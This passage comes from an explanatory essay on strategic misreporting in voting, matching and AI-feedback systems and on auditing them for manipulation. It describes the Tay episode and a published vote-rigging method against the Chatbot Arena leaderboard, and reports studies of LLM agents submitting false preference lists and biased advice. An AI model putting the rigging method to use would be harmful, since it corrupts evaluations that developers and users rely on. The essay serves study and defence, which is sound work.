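A designer using a strategyproof rule should therefore still expect some false reports, and they may not come from people trying to cheat. If people giving feedback on an AI system behave like the Israeli applicants, those who expect to be outvoted may not bother to state what they want. The system would then underestimate support for unpopular views, even though no one could gain by misreporting.

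### Attacks on systems that learn from the public

The best-known case of people manipulating a learning system is still Tay, the Twitter chatbot that pranksters corrupted in 2016. Fickinger and colleagues point out that users knew they could influence Tay and wanted something different from its creators. Microsoft wanted Tay to talk like an ordinary person, while users mostly wanted entertainment, which for some included offensive remarks. The episode doesn't show how many users will try to manipulate a system, and developers today rarely let a chatbot learn from strangers without checks.

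A newer target is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by these votes, and a high rank is valuable publicity. An obvious attack is for a developer to identify its own model's answers and always vote for them. But the site has more than 190 models, so any particular one appears in only about 1 percent of comparisons. According to earlier work, moving up a single place this way could take more than 10,000 votes, including votes on comparisons where the model didn't appear.

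*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that takes much less effort. Chatbot Arena calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models. It fits all the scores together, so a vote on any two models can affect the rank of a third. Suppose an attacker wants to overtake a rival that has often beaten some weaker model. The attacker can vote against the weaker model whenever it appears. The rival's past wins then become weaker evidence of its quality, and its score falls.

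To avoid disturbing the real site, Min and colleagues tested this on a copy of the ranking with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. In their simulations, a few hundred false votes could improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, about 27,000 ordinary new votes moved Microsoft's Phi-3-small up by one place, while the attack moved it up by 15. An attacker must first identify the anonymous models, which the researchers did by training a program to recognize their answers. They told the site about the problem in September 2024.

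The simulations show that the attack can work, but not that anyone has carried it out on the real site. A daily vote limit for each internet address is a serious obstacle for someone who needs 10,000 votes, but much less of one for someone who needs 500 and can spread them over several weeks and addresses.

These numbers don't apply directly to the training of language models. Developers usually choose their labelers and the answers those labelers compare, and a company's rivals can't simply sign up. To measure misreporting among labelers, researchers would need something like Harvard's May survey, with honest answers from the same people when they had nothing to gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists robustness to strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem.

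### How AI agents report for their users

People may soon have AI agents submit many of these reports for them. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, gave agents the preferences of job seekers, students or parents and asked them to submit ranked lists. Five agents competed for five places, and every agent knew everyone's true preferences, so profitable lies were as easy as possible to find. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 runs in each setting. The instructions explained each matching rule but didn't mention whether honesty was the best strategy.

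| Rule | Strategyproof | Honest AI agents | Honest people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The efficiency-adjusted rule changes deferred acceptance to give applicants better places, which makes some lies profitable. The comparison with people is fairest in the first two rows, where the researchers reused the instructions and preferences from an earlier experiment. The people in the last row received different instructions.

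The agents submitted many false lists under immediate acceptance, so they weren't honest out of principle. These lists usually got them a place they liked at least as much as the one an honest list would have got them. People in an earlier experiment had also avoided honest lists under this rule, but they often failed to find the best false ones. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, the agents' false lists often left them worse off. Hoshino and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agents had misunderstood the rule or tried to be too clever.

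Honesty also varied in ways that the theory doesn't explain. Under top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, Gemini's agents were honest only about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Across all the rules, agents were honest 58 percent of the time when the instructions described a job market and 62 percent when they described a school or nursery, even though the problem was the same.

The choice of model can matter even more. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two of Meta's models 30 times each in a strategyproof auction. Llama 4 Scout bid its exact value of 90 every time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. Its average bid was within 1 of the true value, so the inaccurate bids were probably errors rather than a strategy, and the item still went to the right bidder every time. Measurement errors can also look like lies. In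 an early run, the researchers' software recorded the first number in each response as the bid, which was sometimes a step number in Llama 4 Scout's reasoning.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests language models as advisers whose interests differ from those of the decision-maker. The adviser knows the right value of some quantity, such as a budget, but prefers a decision that is higher by a fixed amount, its bias. The study made 39,569 calls to eight models. Without further guidance, the models reported the true value plus their bias. For example, if the right budget is 40 and the bias is 10, the adviser recommends 50. A decision-maker who knows about this habit subtracts 10 and arrives at 40, so the adviser gains nothing.

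Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's theory predicts that a biased adviser will report only a range. When told how many ranges to use, models with stronger reasoning could work out the exact ranges the theory predicts. The best of them did so in 84 to 99 percent of messages, while the weaker models never did. But in 29 of 32 settings, these messages left the adviser worse off than before.

Vagueness fails here because the decision-maker already knows how the adviser behaves. Suppose the adviser's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and its ideal. If the decision-maker responds to each range with the average true value in it, the adviser's expected loss is

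(bias)² + (variance of the true value within the range).

A clear message makes the second term zero, while a vague one increases it without moving the average decision closer to what the adviser wants. An agent that can calculate a textbook strategy may therefore still choose one that doesn't suit its situation.

### Whether AI advisers will make manipulation more common

There is good evidence that software can find lies that benefit the liar. Fickinger and colleagues' algorithm did so for demonstrations, and Hoshino and colleagues' agents did so for ranked lists after reading a plain description of the rule. Auction designers also use such software. An and Du describe systems that train an auction by repeatedly searching for each bidder's most profitable lie and then changing the auction to make that lie less profitable. If the search misses the best lie, the auction looks safer than it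 is, and a bidder with a stronger search program might find a lie that the designers overlooked.

The effect of advisers on the number of false reports would depend on the rule. Under a strategyproof rule, a good adviser should tell people to be honest. This could reduce mistakes like those the Israeli and Hungarian applicants made, since AI agents were honest far more often than people under deferred acceptance. But the agents in that experiment submitted the lists themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether worried applicants would accept an adviser's suggestion to rank an unlikely program first. The organizers in Israel had already given similar advice with limited success.

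Under a manipulable rule, advisers would matter most where few people manipulate now. They could have changed little at Harvard, where most students already manipulated skillfully. They might make a larger difference in elections or in feedback on AI systems, where people have less information and less reason to study the rule. If people score options from 0 to 1, an adviser would need only a person's honest scores and a rough forecast to work out which options to score 1 and which to score 0. Richer and better-educated people would lose some of their present advantage if everyone had such an adviser, but their advantage would grow if only some people could afford a good one. Both predictions are conjectures. The Harvard results also suggest that equal skill may not be a solution, because widespread skill there left far more students clearly worse off than better off.

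A company that advised a million people could also supply the information that individuals lack, because it would know what many of them wanted and could estimate which options were close without waiting for a poll. It could even coordinate their reports. Under equal-variance scales, its advice might be dangerous even without bad intentions. If it told everyone to expect the same two-way race, they could elect an option that nearly all of them hated, like Z in the earlier example. Whether real advisers would behave this way is unknown.

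People's motives also limit how often they manipulate. Spenkuch estimates that about two thirds of German voters whose favorite candidate has no chance vote for that candidate anyway, even though voting tactically in this case is easy and hardly requires an adviser. Some of them may not have known that their favorite would lose, and an adviser could tell them. Others may want to support the candidate they like best, so they would have no use for better tactics. An experiment could separate the two groups by giving advisers to randomly chosen participants and comparing their reports with everyone else's.

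## Auditing an aggregation system for manipulation

An auditor has to work out which false reports would pay under a particular system, how much harm they would do, and whether people seem to be submitting them. Most of this is possible before the system has any users:

1. Write down the rule that the system actually applies, including its scaling and its list of outcomes.
2. Decide what each stakeholder could know about the others.
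3. Compute the most profitable false reports, for individuals and for groups.
4. Record the liar's gain, the loss to everyone else, and the share of cases in which someone can gain.
5. Repeat the calculation with other outcomes and, for a bargaining rule, other disagreement points.
6. Check whether anyone would gain by changing their preferences or sending a delegate.
7. Compare the results with a tolerance chosen in advance.
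8. Once people are using the system, look for signs of manipulation in their reports.

### The rule and what people know

The rule in the documentation may differ from the rule in the code. A team may think that it averages people's utilities when its pooled training ranks answers by Borda count. An and Du warn that labelers become strategic once they understand the rule. The auditor can check which rule the system uses by feeding invented reports through the whole system and examining the output. The auditor's description of the rule should also include steps that nobody thinks of as voting, such as discarding outlying scores or giving active users more weight. For the office, the full description is that the system puts each person's scores for policies A, B and C on a 0-to-1 scale, adds them up and picks the policy with the highest total.

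*Approximate Strategyproofness* (Lubin and Parkes, 2012) distinguishes liars who know everyone else's reports from liars who know only how likely various reports are. Ben gains 0.7 by lying if he knows his colleagues' scores. Suppose instead he knows only that both rank the policies in the order A, B, C, and he considers every score they might give B between 0 and 1 equally likely. Raising his own score for B from 0.7 to 1 then increases B's chance of winning from 24.5 to 50 percent, for an average gain of 0.18.

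Ben also takes no risk, because C loses whatever he reports. Other lies can backfire. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) points out that the median is among the most manipulable rules of its type by one existing measure, yet a voter who knows little about the other votes can't safely exploit it. The auditor should assume that a manipulator has the best information anyone could realistically get, including any running totals the developers publish.

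### Finding the lies

With three people and three policies, an auditor can search by hand for false reports that benefit the person making them. In large groups reporting on a 0-to-1 scale, the auditor only needs to try reports that contain only 0s and 1s. For systems that average demonstrations, the algorithm by Fickinger and colleagues directly computes the best false demonstration.

Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019) offer a more general method in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*. The auditor collects a sample of realistic preferences, lays out a grid of possible true and false reports, and calculates the average gain from each lie on the grid. For several kinds of auction, the paper proves that the largest average gain found this way is close to the largest possible if the grid is fine enough and the sample large enough. A coarse grid can miss successful lies because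 outcomes change in jumps. Suppose an auditor of the office considers only lies that keep Ben's true ranking, and tries scores in steps of 0.1. The highest score the auditor tries for B is 0.9, which produces a tie with A, so the auditor misses the successful lie at 0.95.

Some lies work only for groups. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, a search for individual lies would find nothing, but Ada and Chloe could together avoid paying $50 if both exaggerated. A company of 300 people contains about 45,000 pairs and 4.5 million trios, so the auditor has to choose likely groups to test, such as one customer's employees, accounts that may belong to one person, or users of the same AI adviser. In the office, no group that includes Ada or Chloe would want to change the honest result, because both already get their favorite policy.

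If the stakeholders are AI agents, the auditor can assign their preferences and see what the agents report. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this to test whether language models exploit opportunities to manipulate a vote.

### Gain, harm and frequency

The results for the office are as follows:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Ben's gain if he knows the other reports | 0.7 |
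| Ben's average gain if he knows only the others' rankings | 0.18 |
| Ada's loss | 0.4 |
| Chloe's loss | 0.5 |
| True total, before and after the lie | 2.0 and 1.8 |
| Share of cases in which someone can gain | 50% |

The auditor should also record what happens when others respond. Here Ada can restore A by scoring B at 0.

The last figure in the table is calculated with everyone's ranking fixed and all three scores for B equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone can then gain by misreporting whenever Ada's and Chloe's scores for B add up to more than 1. If A is winning, Ben can make B win, and if B is winning, Ada or Chloe can make A win.

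The figure depends on the assumed preferences. If Ada and Chloe never valued B above 0.5, for example, nobody could ever gain. *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* (2022) warns against extrapolating from such figures because they depend on the assumed preferences and on the numbers of voters and candidates. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) found, in simulations with a million random rankings, that the share of rankings open to one simple kind of lie fell as the number of voters rose. *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012) points out that an opportunity to manipulate matters only if someone can recognize it and work out the lie.

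*How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the benefit of lying by how many extra honest copies of a person's vote would always help that person at least as much as their best lie. This measure requires no utility scale and no assumption about how common different preferences are. In the office example, one more honest colleague with Ben's preferences would raise B to 2.5, against 2.0 for A and C, so one extra vote would help Ben as much as his lie.

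For 1,000 voters and five candidates, the worst-case number is 3 under Borda count, about 500 under ordinary voting for a single candidate, and about 1,000 under instant runoff. Yet instant runoff (also called the Hare method) was the least vulnerable of the eight rules in Green-Armytage's simulations. The rankings conflict because Green-Armytage counted how often strategy helps, while Berker and colleagues measure how powerful a lie can be in the worst case. An auditor who reports only one of these measures can make the same rule look very good or very bad.

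Borda count can also do harm despite its low number, because it can elect an option that nearly everyone hates. Where a few extra votes would help someone as much as the most effective lie, people may find it easier to register extra accounts than to misreport their preferences, so the auditor should also check how the system verifies identities.

### Changing the options, the fallback and the preferences

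Suppose someone adds a policy D, under which the assistant forwards private mail to clients. All three colleagues hate it. For each of them, the gap between their favorite policy and D is 2.5 times the gap between their favorite and their previous worst policy.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.84 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.88 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Honest total | 2.6 | 2.52 | 2.2 | 0 |
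| Total if Ben scores A and B at 0 | 2.0 | 1.64 | 2.2 | 0 |

A still wins if everyone is honest, but Ben can now get C, his favorite, by lying. On the original scale, his lie gains him 1 instead of 0.7 and lowers the true total from 2.0 to 1.0, rather than to 1.8. Removing C from the original list instead leaves only A and B, and nobody can gain by lying. An auditor who tests only the current list would miss both results.

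An audit of a bargaining rule should test the fallback in the same way. When the fallback was to have no assistant, Ben could raise his expected utility from 0.52 to 0.93 by overstating how happy he would be without one. When the fallback was a random draw among the colleagues' favorites, his expected utility was 0.39 if he was honest, and no false score for B could have raised it above 0.47. The random draw leaves him less to gain by lying, but it also gives him a worse result when he is honest.

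Auditing for reshaping needs little extra calculation, because reshaping preferences brings the same gains as lying about them, before subtracting any losses from the change. The auditor then has to ask who could change their preferences while losing little. Ben would lose nothing elsewhere by coming to value B at 0.95. The owner of an AI agent can rewrite its instructions, so if the system uses the agent's preferences as input, the auditor should test every preference that the owner could give it. The auditor must judge the outcomes by the owner's values, not the agent's.

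### How much gain to tolerate

Since few useful rules are strategyproof, a designer may accept an approximately strategyproof one. A rule is ε-approximately strategyproof if no false report can raise anyone's expected utility by more than ε. *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (Mennle and Seuken, 2015) uses a utility scale from 0 to 1 for each person, so an ε of 0.05 means that nobody can gain more than a twentieth of the distance between their worst and best outcomes. Mennle and Seuken caution that these shares, unlike amounts of money, aren't comparable between people.

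The shares also depend on the list of outcomes. After the office adds policy D, Ben's more damaging lie moves him from 0.6 to 1 on the new scale, a measured gain of only 0.4, compared with 0.7 for the original lie. A designer could therefore make a system look safer by adding a terrible option, so the auditor should use the same reference outcomes in every test.

Lubin and Parkes suggest comparing the gain from manipulation with its burden, which includes gathering information, working out the lie and any moral discomfort. To measure both on a scale from 0 (a person's worst outcome) to 1 (their best), the auditor can ask people about gambles. If someone would work an hour for a 2-percentage-point better chance of their best outcome instead of their worst, but not for less, an hour of work counts as a burden of 0.02 for that person. The tolerance should reflect the person for whom lying is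 least burdensome. If free software can compute the lie from published totals, almost the only burden left is moral discomfort, which some people don't feel.

The largest possible gain is a poor test when no money is involved. Lubin and Parkes note that it equals 1 for every rule that isn't strategyproof, once the auditor allows for all the utilities that fit a person's ranking. They also describe measures based on averages and percentiles. Under the assumptions behind the 50 percent figure, Ben's gain with full information averages 0.125 and stays below 0.67 in 95 percent of cases, so the office's rule would fail a tolerance of 0.05 on either measure.

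A designer whose rule fails the audit can mix it with a strategyproof one. If the office added up scores one time in seven and used random dictatorship otherwise, nobody could gain more than 1/7 by misreporting, and Ben's gain would fall to 0.1. The expected total with honest reports would fall from 2.0 to 1.71. Mennle and Seuken prove that the best available rules improve fastest when a designer first relaxes strategyproofness, so even a small tolerance can be worthwhile.

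An audit needs a separate limit on harm to others, because a small gain for the liar can come with a large loss for everyone else. In the earlier example with 11 labelers, the liar gained 0.01 while the group's total fell from about 1 to about 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues measure gains in the same units, so an audit that tolerates gains of up to 0.02 would allow this lie. Their definition also covers only labelers who answer as if they had different weights, so an auditor would have to test separately for those who flip individual answers afterwards.

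### Signs in the reports

Auditors can look for scores bunched at the ends of a 0-to-1 scale, since strategic people in a large group give mostly 0s and 1s, but people who feel strongly or are in a hurry do the same. An even spread of scores doesn't prove honesty either. In *Catch Me if I Can*, a study of peer grading, Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) note that graders may lower some scores and raise others to hide their strategy. When everyone's scores are scaled to have equal variance, a strategic person may give a hated option a middling score.

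Comparisons are just as ambiguous. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) models users who choose between answers from two language models. A fully attentive user with a 60 percent chance of preferring the first model's answer picks it 60 percent of the time. So does a user who always prefers it but pays attention only a fifth of the time and otherwise picks at random. However many choices an auditor collects, they can't tell these two users apart without outside information, such as experts' judgments of the same kinds of answers. A strategic user with a milder preference could also reach 60 percent by exaggerating.

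A second sign of manipulation is that people answer differently when nothing is at stake, as Harvard's students did in a voluntary survey before they submitted their real course lists. But people may also be less careful with answers that have no consequences, so the auditor needs to know how much answers vary when the stakes stay the same.

One person's ratings of equivalent prompts can vary a great deal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various prompts. When the same person rated two prompts that made the same request in different words, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

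Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to people who have no settled opinion or form one on the spot, but an auditor who saw this gap might suspect an organized campaign for looser rules.

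The consistency measure could also misclassify sincere people. It compares how much someone's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who considers some privacy requests harmless and others terrible would therefore look inconsistent. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, but using only the less consistent half also flipped 11. Part of the effect may come from changing who sits on a small panel.

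Filtering out inconsistent people can help a manipulator. A liar who sticks to one false set of scores is consistent, and counts for more once inconsistent people are removed. Repeated questions are still worth including because they show how much ordinary noise to expect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

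Sudden agreement within a group is a third sign. It may mean that the members have coordinated, but they may also have read the same news story or received new instructions. Manipulators can also give different answers while using the same strategy. Stelmakh and colleagues had 55 students play a game in which each player ranked four others and tried to improve their own position. After three rounds of feedback, 96 percent of the players whose strategy the researchers could classify were putting their closest rivals last. Their rankings still differed because they had different rivals.

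Stelmakh and colleagues' test checks whether people's rankings help their own work more than they would if the work were randomly reassigned among them. With a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent and the correct rankings as a reference, the test detected manipulation every time in the fourth round. Without that reference, it did so only 1 percent of the time, although nearly everyone was manipulating. The test also requires knowing which outcomes each person wants, which is possible when companies rate their own models against rivals' but seldom when anonymous users rate a chatbot.

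### What an audit cannot show

A negative result from any of these tests doesn't prove that people are honest. Stelmakh and colleagues' test detects only manipulation that succeeds, and a positive result applies to the group without identifying who lied. Balcan and colleagues restrict their method to average gains from lying, because a sample of preferences can't rule out a rare case in which a lie brings a very large gain.

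False reports can also hide manipulation from an auditor. If Ben raises his score for B from 0.7 to 1 and Ada responds by scoring B at 0, A wins with 2.0 points, against 1.5 for B and 1.0 for C. An auditor who took these reports as everyone's true preferences would find that nobody could gain by changing theirs, even though two of the three reports are false. The auditor therefore needs evidence about preferences from outside the system, such as choices people made before they knew how the system would use those choices.
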